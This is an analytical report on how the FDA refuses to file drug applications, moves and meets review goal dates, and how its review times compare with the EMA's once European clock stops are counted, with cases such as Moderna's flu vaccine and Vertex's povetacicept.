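Moderna's flu vaccine shows how contentious the line between filing and review issues can be. On 10 February 2026, Moderna announced that the FDA had refused to review its application. Fierce Biotech's *FDA accepts filing for Moderna flu vaccine after swift rethink* reports that Vinay Prasad, the agency's vaccine director, objected that the trial's comparison vaccine wasn't the best available standard of care. CBS News' *Moderna says FDA will now review its new flu vaccine* reports that he wanted a brand specifically recommended for people over 65. Moderna replied that it had used an FDA-approved vaccine and that the agency had agreed to the trial's design before it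 began (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

Eight days after Moderna's announcement, the FDA accepted a revised application and set a goal date of 5 August. Moderna now sought full approval only for people aged 50 to 64. For older people, it sought accelerated approval and promised another study. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive thought a public backlash had hurried the agency, since companies usually wait 30 to 60 days for a meeting after a refusal. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Commissioner Marty Makary called the refusal letter "part of the conversation".

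The drug center's manual doesn't govern vaccines, but under its test the choice of comparator looks like a review issue, unless the FDA had warned Moderna against it. Moderna also couldn't have run a new trial in eight days. The FDA seems to have refused to start the review so it could negotiate what Moderna could claim and what it would study next, not because the data couldn't be reviewed.

### How often the FDA refuses, and why

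Refusal letters are mostly confidential, so the best evidence comes from inside the agency. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) uses the FDA's internal database to study 2,475 applications that the drug center received from 2008 to 2017. About half were new drug applications, and the rest sought new uses or patient groups for approved drugs. The FDA issued 103 refusal letters for 98 (4 percent) of the applications. It refused 6.2 percent of the new drug applications and 1.9 percent of the others.

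The letters gave 644 reasons, with a median of four per letter.

| Type of deficiency | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, manufacturing and quality controls | 125 | 19% |
| Clinical safety | 102 | 16% |
| Clinical efficacy | 94 | 15% |
| Other scientific and technical matters | 223 | 35% |
| Organisation of the application and legal matters | 100 | 16% |

About 84 percent of the reasons were therefore scientific or technical, and 46 of the letters cited a problem with the evidence that the drug worked. This suggests the FDA rarely refuses an application over formatting alone. But the researchers, all FDA staff, classified the reasons the agency gave and didn't test whether the refusals were justified. A case like Moderna's would have counted as scientific.

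In 27 of the 103 letters, the FDA said the company had not followed the agency's earlier advice or addressed problems it had raised. Nine of those cases involved trial design and seven involved chemistry or manufacturing. The published checklists are more likely to help companies that overlooked something than companies that already had the FDA's advice.

When the FDA later released the checklists, it reported more than 200 refusals in ten years. That is over twice the number of refused applications in the study, but it probably covers more kinds of application, including biological products. The higher count doesn't show that refusals have become more common.

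### What happens to the drugs

By July 2019, companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, and the FDA had approved 38 of those. The median time to resubmit was 182 days, but a quarter took more than 460 days. Another 37 applications had stayed refused for a median of about six years.

The 38 approved applications took a median of 784 days from original submission to approval. According to Chahal and colleagues, this was 16 to 18 months longer than the approval time for all applications the FDA reviewed in 2018. The refusals may not have caused the whole difference. Applications with serious gaps would probably have taken longer anyway, and some went through several review cycles after the company resubmitted. PTC's Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received two refusals and a complete response letter over 12 years before the company withdrew it, according to Citeline's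 *US FDA Inconsistency?*.

Companies take longer to resubmit drugs with new active ingredients after a refusal, with an average of 426 days (about 14 months), according to the FDA. A few very long delays can raise an average, so the typical company may take less time.

### Filing over protest

A company that disagrees with a refusal can ask for an informal conference within 30 days. After the conference it can insist that the FDA file the application, with or without corrections, which is called filing over protest. The FDA then has to review it. The filing date becomes 60 days after the company asked for the conference, so if the FDA refused on day 60, the filing date would fall between day 120 and day 150 instead of on day 60.

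That is much faster than waiting six months or more to resubmit, but few companies try it. Companies did this for only four of the new drug applications in the study, and the FDA approved none of them. Four applications are too few to show much, since even if each had a 40 percent chance of approval, all four would fail about one time in eight.

The rules also make success unlikely. According to the eCFR, the deficiency that led to the refusal is itself a legal ground for denying approval if the company doesn't correct it, so the company has to convince the FDA that its original objection was wrong. The option is most useful to a company that thinks the FDA has misread its application, or that can fix the problem by the time of the conference.

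### What disappears from the figures

The FDA calculates its on-time percentages from the applications it has filed, meaning accepted for review. Its fiscal year 2025 *Performance Report to Congress* excludes applications the agency refused to file and those that companies withdrew within 60 days. The report defines a resubmission as a response to a letter the FDA issues at the end of a review, such as a complete response letter. A company that returns after a refusal has received no such letter, so its application counts as new and gets a new filing review and goal date.

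Suppose the FDA refuses a standard application for a drug with a new active ingredient on day 60, and the company takes the median 182 days to fix and resubmit it. If the FDA then uses another 60 days for filing and ten months for the review, the company gets its answer 606 days after it first applied. The FDA can report one review that met its ten-month goal, and no goal-date statistic includes the 242 days before the second submission.

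The agency's median approval times probably also leave out the days before the second submission. They are measured from the date the FDA received the application, which for a refused application is presumably the date it was resubmitted. When a drug needs more than one review cycle, the median includes the time the company spent fixing its application. Six months of laboratory work would therefore count if it followed a complete response letter, but probably not if it followed a refusal.

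The FDA does keep track of refusals for other purposes, such as calculating fees. Citeline's *How Math Errors May Have Cost US FDA Millions In PDUFA Fees* explains that a refused application counts as a quarter of a full application if the company paid the full fee.

Outsiders can't easily learn about these refusals, because the FDA generally may not disclose them for drugs it hasn't approved. Companies may, but they disclosed only 16 of the 103 refusal letters that Chahal and colleagues studied. No company published a full letter, and they revealed only 35 of the 644 reasons for refusal. Companies listed on US stock markets disclosed a third of their letters, while private companies disclosed one of 35. The FDA posted redacted letters for 29 of the 38 applications it later approved, typically almost three years after the refusal. As of July 2019, 66 letters were still secret.

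An FDA report recommended in 2010 that the agency publish refusal letters when it sends them, but the agency had not done so by the time of the study. It has since put many complete response letters in an online database, which doesn't cover refusals. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reports that these disclosures seem to have stopped.

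### Does refusing early save time?

The FDA argues that refusals can get drugs approved sooner, because a company learns about a serious gap after two months and can start fixing it, instead of finding out from a complete response letter about a year after applying. The table compares the two timelines for the same application, assuming that the company needs 182 days to fix the gap either way and that the FDA approves the fixed version.

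| Stage | Days if the FDA refuses | Days if the FDA reviews and then declines |
|---|---|---|
| First filing review | 60 | 60 |
| Full review of the flawed application | 0 | 304 |
| Company repairs the application | 182 | 182 |
| Second filing review | 60 | 0 |
| Review of the repaired application | 304 | 183 |
| Total | 606 | 729 |

A refusal adds one 60-day filing review, while a complete response letter adds a review cycle of about six months. Refusal is therefore 123 days faster, however long the applicant takes to fix the application.

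Whether a refusal saves time depends on what would have happened without it. A filing review finds only the obvious gaps, and the full review may uncover others. If the corrected application needs a second cycle anyway, the refusal has saved no time and may have added months. Refusal also adds time if the company could have supplied the missing material during the first review. Even with a three-month extension for a major amendment, that review would have ended on day 455, 151 days sooner than after a refusal. The FDA's case for refusing is therefore strong when an application has no adequate trial, and much weaker when it lacks an analysis the company could finish in two months.

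Refusals might also protect the agency's record, since they remove difficult applications from the statistics. The FDA's draft guidance connects refusals with its promise to review applications on time. But the agency doesn't need refusals to meet its goals, because a complete response letter sent by the goal date also meets them. An application with an obvious gap should be one of the easier ones to turn down by that date.

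Refusals have a larger effect on another published figure, the share of applications approved in the first review cycle. In preliminary data, this share was 68 percent for standard applications filed in fiscal year 2024. If the FDA had refused 6.2 percent of applications, as it did in the study, counting each refusal as a failed first attempt would lower the share only modestly, to about 64 percent.

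Saving reviewers' time is the more convincing motive. When the FDA refuses an application that probably can't succeed, reviewers in every discipline avoid most of a ten-month review and can work on other drugs. This matters more when staff are scarce. In fiscal year 2025 the FDA reported high attrition and filled only 17 of the 44 posts it had promised under the fee programme. But a short-staffed agency also has more reason to refuse an application it could have reviewed, and outsiders can seldom tell when it has done so while the refusal letters stay secret.

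## How can the FDA's goal date move, and what happens when a review ends without approval?

When the FDA accepts an application for review, it sets a goal date by which it has committed to act. Companies announce this date to investors and plan their launches around it. Because the agency can move the date, and can meet it by rejecting the drug, a drug can wait two and a half years for approval while the FDA meets every goal.

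### The goals, and when the count starts

The FDA's current goals are to review 90 percent of standard applications within ten months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. These goals cover applications the FDA receives between October 2022 and September 2027. For new molecular entities (drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved) and new biological products, such as antibodies and vaccines, the count starts after the 60-day filing review. For other new drugs, it starts when the FDA receives the application.

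Until 2012, the ten months started when the FDA received the application for all of these applications. When Congress renewed the fee programme that year, the FDA promised companies more contact during reviews of new molecular entities and biological products, and it got the extra 60 days partly to allow time for this.

The change makes it hard to compare on-time figures from before and after 2012. FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025* lists every application the agency approved between October 2024 and September 2025, including 22 standard applications for new molecular entities and biological products that were approved in their first cycle. The fastest took 10.8 months from submission, and 11 took 12.0 months. The FDA counts 20 of the 22 as on time, but all 22 would have been late under the old rule. Some of these reviews would probably have gone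 faster with an earlier deadline, because reviewers plan their work around the deadline.

The table gives the latest time at which an action is still on time, in months from the day the FDA receives the submission.

| Submission | Normal goal | Goal after an extension |
|---|---|---|
| New molecular entity or biological product, standard | 12 | 15 |
| New molecular entity or biological product, priority | 8 | 11 |
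| Other new drug, standard | 10 | 13 |
| Other new drug, priority | 6 | 9 |
| Resubmission with small corrections | 2 | 5 |
| Resubmission with larger changes | 6 | 9 |

The extra contact since 2012 follows a timetable. By day 74, the FDA tells the company about any problems it noticed during the filing review. Around the middle of the review, staff call the company to describe the significant issues they have found so far. The two sides then hold a late-cycle meeting, normally at least three months before the goal date in a standard review and two months in a priority review. At least ten days before that meeting, the FDA sends the company a memo on the main deficiencies. The company should therefore learn about serious problems while it still has time to respond, and its response is often the reason a goal date moves.

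### Three more months

A major amendment can move the goal date by three months, once per cycle. The FDA gives four examples of such amendments in its commitment letter:

- a major new report on a study of the drug's safety or efficacy
- a major re-analysis of a study already in the application
- a new safety programme that restricts how doctors or pharmacies supply the drug
- a significant change to a safety programme of that kind.

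These are only examples, so reviewers have some freedom in deciding what counts. Before the 2012 renewal, an amendment could move the goal date only if it arrived in the three months before that date. Now an amendment can move it whenever it arrives in the cycle, even if reviewers have eight months left.

The FDA decides whether to extend a review, and the company has no right to an extension and can't veto one. The agency has committed, "except in rare circumstances", to extend a review only when the new material could resolve the remaining problems and lead to approval in the same cycle. An extension is therefore usually a mildly good sign for the company. If the reviewers already think the drug needs another trial, they should send a complete response letter on the original date.

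The rule makes sense when an application is close to approval. Suppose reviewers find one last problem a month before the goal date, and the company answers with a large re-analysis. Without an extension, the FDA would have to rush its assessment or turn the application down. The company could submit the same re-analysis the day after a complete response letter, but the goal for the second review would be six months, while an extension adds only three.

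The FDA's extension is three months even if the company answers in two days, unlike an EU clock stop. But the FDA sometimes acts before the new date. It approved Bizengri, a cancer drug, 9.0 months after submission, although the extended goal date allowed 11.

A separate rule lets the FDA add three months if it finds that it needs to inspect a factory the application didn't list.

### A late question about povetacicept

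The FDA's goal date for deciding on povetacicept, a kidney drug from the American company Vertex, was 30 November 2026. The drug treats IgA nephropathy, a disease in which immune proteins build up in the kidneys and damage them. On 24 November, the FDA told Vertex it was extending the review to 28 February 2027. According to *FDA Extends Povetacicept Review in IgA Nephropathy to February 2027* (Hillenbrand, 2026), the agency had asked for information late in the review. Vertex answered promptly, and the FDA classified the answer as a major amendment.

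Vertex hasn't disclosed what the FDA wanted to know. The company is seeking accelerated approval, which relies on an early sign of benefit, based on an interim analysis of a trial that is still running. After 36 weeks, the amount of protein in patients' urine had fallen by 52 percent with the drug and by 4 percent with a placebo. The trial's main measure, how fast patients lose kidney function, will be based on data from week 104. The FDA's question may have concerned these results, but it could equally have been about side effects or manufacturing.

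If the FDA is following its own rule, it thinks it may be able to approve Vertex's drug in this review cycle. The delay probably hurts Vertex more than it hurts patients, because the FDA approved atacicept, which works the same way, in July 2026.

The case also points to a weakness in the rule, because the FDA chose both when to ask its question and how to classify the answer. A review team that had fallen behind could request a large analysis late in the cycle and gain three months, and the agency would still record the review as on time. Nothing suggests that this happened with povetacicept, and reviewers who find a real gap in November have to ask about it then. But outsiders who can't see the question or the answer can't tell whether a late request filled a real gap or bought time.

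### When the answer is no

The FDA can meet its goal by issuing a complete response letter, and it also counts a company's withdrawal of its application as an action. The company withdrew one application for Otezla, an Amgen psoriasis drug, after 8.1 months. It applied again more than six years later and won approval after a ten-month review. The FDA met its goal both times, and the whole process took 92.5 months.

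The FDA gives companies more time to respond than the EMA does. Under its regulations, the FDA can treat an application as withdrawn if the company doesn't respond to a complete response letter within a year, but the company can ask for more time.

A resubmission has to address every deficiency in the letter. The FDA puts resubmissions with only small corrections, such as label changes, in Class 1 and larger ones in Class 2. It counts both classes together when it calculates whether it met its 90 percent target. If a company made the FDA file its application over protest, the resubmission goals don't apply, and the FDA reviews any resubmission when staff are available.

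Second cycles are common. In the first cycle, the FDA approved between 50 and 68 percent of the standard applications it received in each fiscal year from 2015 to 2024.

### Thirty months with every goal met

Suppose a company submits a standard application for a new molecular entity. In month 11 it sends a major amendment, and the FDA extends the review. The reviewers still find problems and send a complete response letter on the new goal date. The company takes nine months to address them and resubmits, and the FDA uses all six months allowed for a Class 2 resubmission.

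| Month | What happens | Time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The application arrives | – |
| 2 | The FDA files the application and the ten-month count starts | 2 months, completeness check |
| 12 | The original goal date passes | 10 months, agency time |
| 15 | The FDA sends a complete response letter on the extended goal date | 3 months, agency time |
| 24 | The company resubmits | 9 months, applicant time |
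| 30 | The FDA approves the drug on its second goal date | 6 months, agency time |

The total is 30 months: two for the completeness check, 19 of agency time and nine of applicant time. The FDA can report that it finished two reviews on time, although investors who were first told to expect a decision in month 12 have waited 18 months longer.

Rapiblyk, an injection for abnormally fast heart rhythms, took 29.8 months, very close to this total, without any extension. Its first review took 12.0 months and ended in a complete response letter. The company resubmitted 12.0 months later, and the FDA approved the drug 5.8 months after that. The FDA met its goal for both reviews.

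Such a long wait isn't unusual for a drug that needs a second try. The FDA's list for fiscal year 2025 contains 140 approvals. Five of them are tentative, which means another company's patent or exclusive rights still block sales. Of the 140 applications, 39 went through more than one review cycle, and their median time from first submission to approval was 27.7 months. The FDA met every goal for 33 of the 39.

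The companies caused much of the wait. They took a median of about seven months to answer a first complete response letter, close to the nine in the example, but the maker of Mezofy, a form of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, took more than four years. These figures exclude companies that never responded.

In the most extreme case, the Indian company Cipla received eight complete response letters for an HIV combination pill. The FDA was on time in all nine review cycles but did not tentatively approve the pill until the ninth, six and a half years after the first submission.

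### Elamipretide

Stealth BioTherapeutics applied for approval of elamipretide, a drug for Barth syndrome, a rare inherited disease that weakens the heart and muscles. In January 2025 the FDA extended the goal date by three months, to 29 April, and then missed the new date. It sent a complete response letter in May, 15.5 months after the application arrived. Stealth resubmitted 3.0 months later, and the FDA took another 1.1 months to approve the drug, under the name Forzinity, in September. The approval came 19.6 months after the original application.

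The extension should have meant that the FDA saw a chance of approval in the first cycle. It approved the drug in the second cycle instead, through accelerated approval, based on an improvement in muscle strength. If the agency had sent its letter in January and every later step had taken the same time, patients would have had the drug about three and a half months sooner. However, the reviewers may have needed those months to work out that accelerated approval was possible, and an earlier letter might have led Stealth to run a new trial.

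The second review took less than a fifth of its six-month goal, probably because the reviewers already knew the data well. The goal is an upper limit, and the FDA can choose to finish much sooner.

Official figures show two late reviews among the 40 priority applications for new molecular entities and biological products from fiscal year 2024. One was the first review cycle for elamipretide, which the FDA lists as a priority application, although a goal date in January 2025 fits the standard timetable. The other was for Symvess, a laboratory-grown blood vessel for patients with injured arteries, which the FDA approved after 12.3 months, against a limit of eight.

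### How often the FDA meets its goals

The FDA has ten review goals, covering new applications, resubmissions and changes to drugs already on the market. It met all ten for submissions from fiscal year 2024, up from eight the year before, according to its *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2024*. The table shows the 2024 results for new drugs.

| Submissions received in fiscal year 2024 | On time | Share |
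|---|---|---|
| New molecular entities and biological products, priority | 38 of 40 | 95% |
| New molecular entities and biological products, standard | 27 of 29 | 93% |
| Other new drugs, priority | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| Other new drugs, standard | 46 of 47 | 98% |
| Resubmissions, both classes | 51 of 53 | 96% |

The four late reviews in the first two rows were for elamipretide, Symvess, Ekterly (a treatment for swelling attacks) and Novavax's COVID-19 vaccine. The FDA had approved all four by the end of September 2025, so lateness at this level clearly does not amount to rejection.

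The missed goals in the FDA's list of approvals vary widely in length. The first review of penpulimab, a cancer antibody, took 30.1 months, twice the time the FDA was allowed even with an extension. The first review of Bondlido, a lidocaine product, took 10.1 months against a goal of ten. The FDA counted each as one missed goal. Bondlido's review may have been on time, because the FDA's method of converting days into months used to ignore leap years.

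Extensions don't appear in the on-time percentages, but the FDA marks them in its list of approvals. It marked 15 of the 140 applications approved in fiscal year 2025 as extended, or 11 percent. The true number is probably 16, because one unmarked drug, Khindivi, took 12.9 months against a ten-month goal and still counts as on time.

Of the 15 extended reviews, 11 ended in approval and four in a complete response letter. The real approval rate for extended reviews is probably lower, because the list contains only drugs that were eventually approved and leaves out any whose rejection the company hasn't yet overcome. So the figures aren't good evidence that the FDA saves extensions for drugs it can approve.

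Extensions have mattered more in some years. The median approval time for standard applications rose from 12.0 months in fiscal year 2022 to 15.0 in 2023, then fell back to 11.9. The FDA attributes the rise partly to a larger share of new molecular entities in 2023, many of which had three-month extensions. With an extension, a new molecular entity is allowed 15 months, so a typical review that year could run three months longer and still be on time.

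### The effect of staff losses

At the end of September 2025, the FDA was meeting eight of its ten goals for submissions from fiscal year 2025. It attributes the misses to unusually high staff turnover, which is a plausible explanation. A government hiring pause stopped the agency from advertising jobs to outside candidates. Reviewing an application for a new molecular entity or biological product takes an average of about 7,800 staff hours, roughly a year's work for four people, so losing experienced reviewers can soon delay reviews.

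The two misses are weak evidence, though, because in a group of fewer than ten, one late review is enough to miss a 90 percent target. The FDA had finished seven priority reviews of other new drugs and six reviews of resubmitted applications for new uses of approved drugs, and one review in each group was late. The agency could still meet its goal for those priority reviews, because it had yet to classify 13 applications as standard or priority. If at least two became priority applications and no more reviews were late, it would reach 90 percent.

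The good results are just as uncertain. The FDA reported that it was on time for 100 percent of standard new molecular entities and biological products from 2025, but it had finished only four of those 30 reviews.

The shortage has outlasted that fiscal year, with over 1,000 FDA jobs still open in November 2026, according to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026). The damage may be slow to show in the on-time percentages. Managers can protect the main goals by moving reviewers off other work, and the FDA says its remaining staff tried to take on the extra work. A team without enough time can also extend a review when the company sends a major amendment, or send a complete response letter where a better-staffed team might have settled the last questions by the goal date. Neither would lower the on-time percentage, so a rise in extensions or a fall in first-cycle approvals would be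 a better warning sign.

### The next set of goals

The FDA's current goals expire in September 2027. The agency has released a proposed commitment letter that sets out performance goals and programme changes for fiscal years 2028 to 2032, according to *PDUFA VIII*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. Congress has to renew the fee programme before the new goals can take effect. Liu reports that the FDA has quietly shelved the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, a pilot programme of faster reviews outside the ordinary goals, which Makary started when he led the agency.

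## Does pausing the clock hide how long a review takes?

In 2025, EU reviews lasted an average of 421 days from the start of the evaluation to the European Commission's decision, about twice the EMA's 210-day limit. The EMA publishes this average on its web page *Key figures in 2025*, so clock stops don't hide the total, but they make it easy to quote a figure that leaves out months of waiting. They also make European reviews hard to compare with American ones, because the FDA accounts for the same months differently.

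### The same drugs with and without pauses

In a study published in the Annals of Internal Medicine in October 2023, Kerstin Vokinger, Miquel Serra-Burriel and colleagues measured how much difference the pauses make. Among new drugs approved between 2011 and 2020, they compared review times for the 241 that had won approval in the United States, the EU and Switzerland. Their main measure was the time from submission to approval excluding clock stops, and they then repeated the comparison with clock stops included.

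According to Pink Sheet's *Watching The Clock Stop*, the median review time without clock stops was 39 weeks in the United States and 44 weeks in both the EU and Switzerland, and the EMA was on average 6 percent slower than the FDA. With clock stops included, the EMA was 29 percent slower and Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, was 39 percent slower. The researchers concluded that the three agencies spend similar amounts of time reviewing a drug, and that Europe looks much slower because its system is set up differently.

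The EU's 44 weeks (308 days) cover more than the scientific review. The EMA's 210-day review and the 67-day Commission stage add up to 277 days, and validation and the wait for a start date could easily account for the remaining 31.

Europe's median of 44 is 13 percent higher than the FDA's 39, but its average is only 6 percent higher. This is probably because some American drugs take years to get through several review cycles, which raises the FDA's average but hardly affects its median. If so, the averages understate how much longer a typical drug takes in Europe.

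The study also found that clock stops explained about 74 percent of the variation in total review time. This doesn't mean that pauses take up 74 percent of a review. It means that most of the difference between a quick review and a slow one comes from the pauses. Total time is agency time (A) plus paused time (P), so if the two vary independently, the share that pauses explain is

**variance of P ÷ (variance of A + variance of P)**

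For the share to be 74 percent, the variance of the pauses has to be about 2.8 times that of agency time, and their standard deviation about 1.7 times as large. The real ratio may be different, because weak applications probably lengthen both the pauses and agency time. But one would expect a result like this from the EU's rules, which limit the agency's time and set no legal maximum for the company's.

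### How long European reviews last

The EMA's average total review time was 465 days in 2023 and 434 in 2024, according to its *Key figures in 2024*. Subtracting the average clock stop gives a rough estimate of how long the EMA and the Commission took.

| Average days | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of evaluation to Commission decision | 434 | 421 |
| Clock stops | 182 | 159 |
| Remainder | 252 | 262 |

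The subtraction assumes that both averages cover the same reviews, but they may not. The total can only include medicines that received a Commission decision, while the clock-stop average might include some that didn't. The EMA's mid-year figures for clock stops cover only new active substances and biosimilars. If the 159-day average also leaves out generics, which probably have shorter pauses, the subtraction removes too many days and makes the remainder too small.

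Still, 262 days is plausible, because it is just under the 277 days that the EMA and the Commission are allowed together. The 159 days aren't just extensions, because that would have left only 142 days for the assessment and the Commission's decision, and the assessment alone averaged 190 days in the first half of 2025, according to EMA.

The average pause fell by 23 days between 2024 and 2025, but the average total time fell by only 13. Either the EMA and the Commission took about ten days longer, or the averages cover somewhat different medicines.

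Averages also hide how much individual reviews differ. *Analysis of Historical European Medicines Agency (EMA) Marketing Authorization (MA) Timelines* (Skowron, Bendre and colleagues, 2025) uses dates from 92 EMA public assessment reports, published between January 2018 and November 2024, for cancer drugs approved on the standard timetable. The median time from submission to the Commission's decision was 428 days, but times ranged from 140 to 1,019 days. Most reviews (66) had two clock stops, and some had as many as five.

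The first clock stop had a median length of 85 days and the second 29, both slightly under the standard three months and one month. The longest first clock stop was 600 days, more than three times the six months that the committee's guideline normally allows. A few pauses like that can raise an average considerably, so the typical company may be much more punctual than the EMA's averages suggest. (Subtracting the two medians from 428 would not give the median agency time, because the median for each stage can come from a different drug.)

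### Why American and European totals are hard to compare

When researchers include the pauses in review time, they consistently find that the FDA is faster, but the size of the gap depends on which drugs they choose. *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* covers cancer drugs from the 2010s. *FDA first to global follow-on* covers cancer approvals that both agencies expedited. *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* (Health Affairs) covers most kinds of new drug that either agency approved from 2014 to 2018. Swissmedic's *Benchmarking 2025* (2026) covers 36 drugs that Switzerland approved in 2025 and that companies had also submitted to the FDA and the EMA.

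| Source | Drugs | FDA median, days | EMA median, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cancer Therapy Approval Timings, Review Speed, and Publication of Pivotal Registration Trials* | Cancer drugs, 2010–2019 | 200 | 426 |
| *FDA first to global follow-on* | Cancer approvals expedited by both agencies | 214 | 419 |
| *Review Times For New Drugs And Submission Delays* | New drugs approved 2014–2018 | 292 (9.6 months) | 429 (14.1 months) |
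| Swissmedic | Drugs submitted to all three agencies | 266 | 420 |

The EMA's median is almost the same in all four samples. It is also close to the standard timetable of 397 days with the usual pauses, plus a few weeks for validation. However, the Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a London research group, puts the EMA at 448 days for 2025, according to Swissmedic's *CIRS study on authorisation times for human medicinal products* (2026).

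The FDA's median varies much more. The median for all the novel drugs it approved in 2024 was 11.7 months, or about 356 days, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*, which is three months longer than in Swissmedic's sample. Companies probably submit their strongest drugs in several countries, so a sample of drugs submitted everywhere is likely to contain more priority reviews and fewer failed first attempts.

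The FDA also uses special routes for promising drugs more often than the EMA. According to Swissmedic, 75 percent of the FDA's new drugs went through at least one such route between 2021 and 2025, compared with 36 percent at the EMA. But the gap in review times remains when only expedited drugs are compared, as the second row of the table shows. One reason may be that Europe's expedited routes include conditional approval, which lets a company apply with less data but doesn't in itself shorten the timetable.

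The EMA and FDA clocks measure different things, even for the same drug. Suppose reviewers at both agencies find, six months into a review, that the company needs three months to re-analyse a trial. At the EMA, those three months are applicant time. At the FDA, they are agency time if the review continues, with or without an extension. If the FDA sends a complete response letter instead, they fall between two reviews.

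The comparison without clock stops therefore favors the European reviews, because Vokinger and colleagues could subtract waiting time from them but not from the FDA's, which have no clock stops. The FDA's 39 weeks include any days when reviewers were waiting for an answer, and presumably also the months between cycles for drugs that needed more than one. Without that waiting, the FDA's lead would be larger. This makes the finding that the agencies review at a similar pace weaker than the finding that European reviews take longer overall.

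Total time is the better measure for patients because it doesn't depend on how an agency labels each day, but it covers the whole system, not only the reviewers' work. For the cancer drugs from the 2010s, the European total includes a median of 62 days between the EMA's opinion and the Commission's decision, a stage the United States doesn't have.

Total time also starts only when a company applies, and companies usually apply to the FDA first. The Health Affairs paper concludes that countries get new drugs at different times more because of late applications than because of slow reviews. That is true of Canada, Japan and Australia, but apparently not of the EU. Companies applied to the EMA an average of only about a month and a half later than to the FDA, while the EMA's median review was four and a half months longer than the FDA's.

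### Leaving out failures

An agency can look faster if researchers count only first review cycles or only approved drugs. Suppose ten companies apply to the FDA, which approves seven of the drugs after 12 months and sends the other three companies complete response letters. Two of them resubmit and win approval in month 28, while the third gives up.

The average first cycle lasted 12 months. Approved drugs waited an average of 15.6 months, but the median wait was still 12 because most needed only one cycle. Both waiting times exclude the third company's drug. The median alone doesn't show that this drug never reached patients, or that two others took more than twice as long as the median.

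The FDA's actual figures have the same problem. More than a quarter of the applications it approved in fiscal year 2025 needed more than one cycle, so a first-cycle figure would leave out much of their wait. Second cycles have some effect on the medians. In 2024 the FDA's drug center had a median of 11.8 months for novel drugs, compared with 10.6 at its biologics center. Pink Sheet attributes the difference to the biologics center having fewer multicycle reviews and more priority reviews.

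The FDA is still faster when the extra cycles are counted. An older study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that it was faster than the EMA and Health Canada even though many of its drugs needed several reviews, according to RAPS. But a second cycle can make the FDA slower on an individual drug. Among the cancer drugs from the 2010s, the FDA was faster on all except lutetium dotatate, which involved a resubmission and which the EMA reviewed in 120 fewer days.

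Counting only approved drugs also makes the EMA look faster. In 2025, about a fifth of the applications that reached an outcome were refused or withdrawn. Companies withdrew mostly because their data were insufficient. The 421-day average excludes these applications unless they later succeed. If one of these companies applies again two years later, the new review presumably starts from day 1.

One of that year's refusals was for Rezurock, a treatment for a transplant complication. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee changed its opinion in January 2026. An average based on the medicines recommended in 2025 would leave Rezurock out, even though its original review ended that year.

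No choice of sample avoids these problems. Including only drugs that every agency approved leaves out failures and drugs that companies never submitted everywhere, while including everything each agency approved means comparing different drugs. According to AJMC's *Drug Development-to-Reimbursement Timelines Show Little Progress Over a Decade* (2026), a 2026 study by Vokinger's group took the second approach, with 519 drugs in the United States and 412 each in France and Germany, and the researchers list the difference between the samples as a limitation.

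### Whose time is a pause?

During a clock stop labelled "applicant time", the company has to act next, but either side may have caused the delay. The company may have submitted a weak application or chosen to wait for better data, or the reviewers may have asked an unnecessary question or asked a good one too late.

The EMA's figures offer some support for the view that weak applications lengthen reviews. In 2024, 60 percent of the medicines the committee recommended had received scientific advice from the agency during development. Reviews of medicines with advice averaged 412 days, compared with 434 overall. If both averages cover the same medicines, reviews of those without advice must have averaged about 467 days, 55 more than those with it.

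The difference is striking because medicines without advice probably include more generics, which should be easier to review. But companies that ask for advice may be better organised. The figures also don't show how much of the 55 days was paused time.

The EMA gave assessors workbooks and held workshops in 2025 as part of its effort to cut "nice-to-have" questions, according to its *Annual activity report 2025* (2026). This suggests the agency accepts that reviewers, and not only companies, are responsible for some of the waiting. Its figures don't show how many days such questions have added.

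Pink Sheet found that companies managed without extra time when the EMA refused it, so some pauses are clearly a choice. Writing answers is also unlikely to take 600 days. A company that paused for that long was probably waiting for new data or solving a serious problem, such as one at a factory. But the committee had to agree to the pause, so even then the company wasn't solely responsible.

Other pauses involve people outside the company. *European priority review vouchers for neglected disease product development* also notes that the EMA makes an exception for inspections, allowing a longer clock stop. During that stop, the company might have finished its answers and be waiting only for the inspector.

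Both sides often share the blame for a delay, and recording it as applicant time or agency time doesn't settle who was at fault. Suppose that on day 180 the committee asks about a side effect that was in the application from the start, and the company needs a month to answer. The reviewers could have asked on day 120, and the company could have explained the side effect properly in the first place. The EMA would record the month as applicant time. If an FDA question led to a major amendment, as with Vertex's kidney drug, the extra three months would count as agency time.

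### What outsiders can and can't see

The EMA's average total time is public, and its mid-year report lists average assessment time and average clock-stop time in the same table. The 2025 targets in that table are 205 days for assessments and 180 days for clock stops. The clock-stop target is surprisingly lenient, because the standard pauses add up to only 120 days. The average clock-stop time of 159 days therefore meets the target, even though it is 39 days longer than the standard pauses.

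Outsiders can also reconstruct the timeline of individual reviews, at least for approved drugs, because the public assessment reports contain the dates that Skowron and colleagues used. For a study of priority review vouchers, the EMA provided data already divided into active time, clock stops and authorisation time.

People who see a single number without its definition are the most likely to be misled. Endpoints News' *US vs. Europe* opens its account of the Annals study by giving the median time "from submission to approval" as 39 weeks in the United States and 44 in Europe, without mentioning that the researchers had removed the clock stops. A patient who read this would expect a European review to take about ten months, when the typical one takes about 14. An investor who knows only the 210-day limit would underestimate the time by even more.

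For the first half of 2025, the EMA's mid-year report gives an average clock stop of 133 days for new active substances and biosimilars, while its board summary gives 150 days, perhaps for a different group of medicines. Neither average shows why the clock stopped, so the figures can't settle the argument about who is responsible for the stops.

The US FDA's list of approvals gives the length of each review cycle, so readers can work out that Rapiblyk, for example, took 30 months even though the agency met every goal. But the list doesn't show how much of each cycle the FDA spent waiting for the company. A 12-month review that included three months of waiting for answers would be listed as 12 months, the same as one with no waiting.

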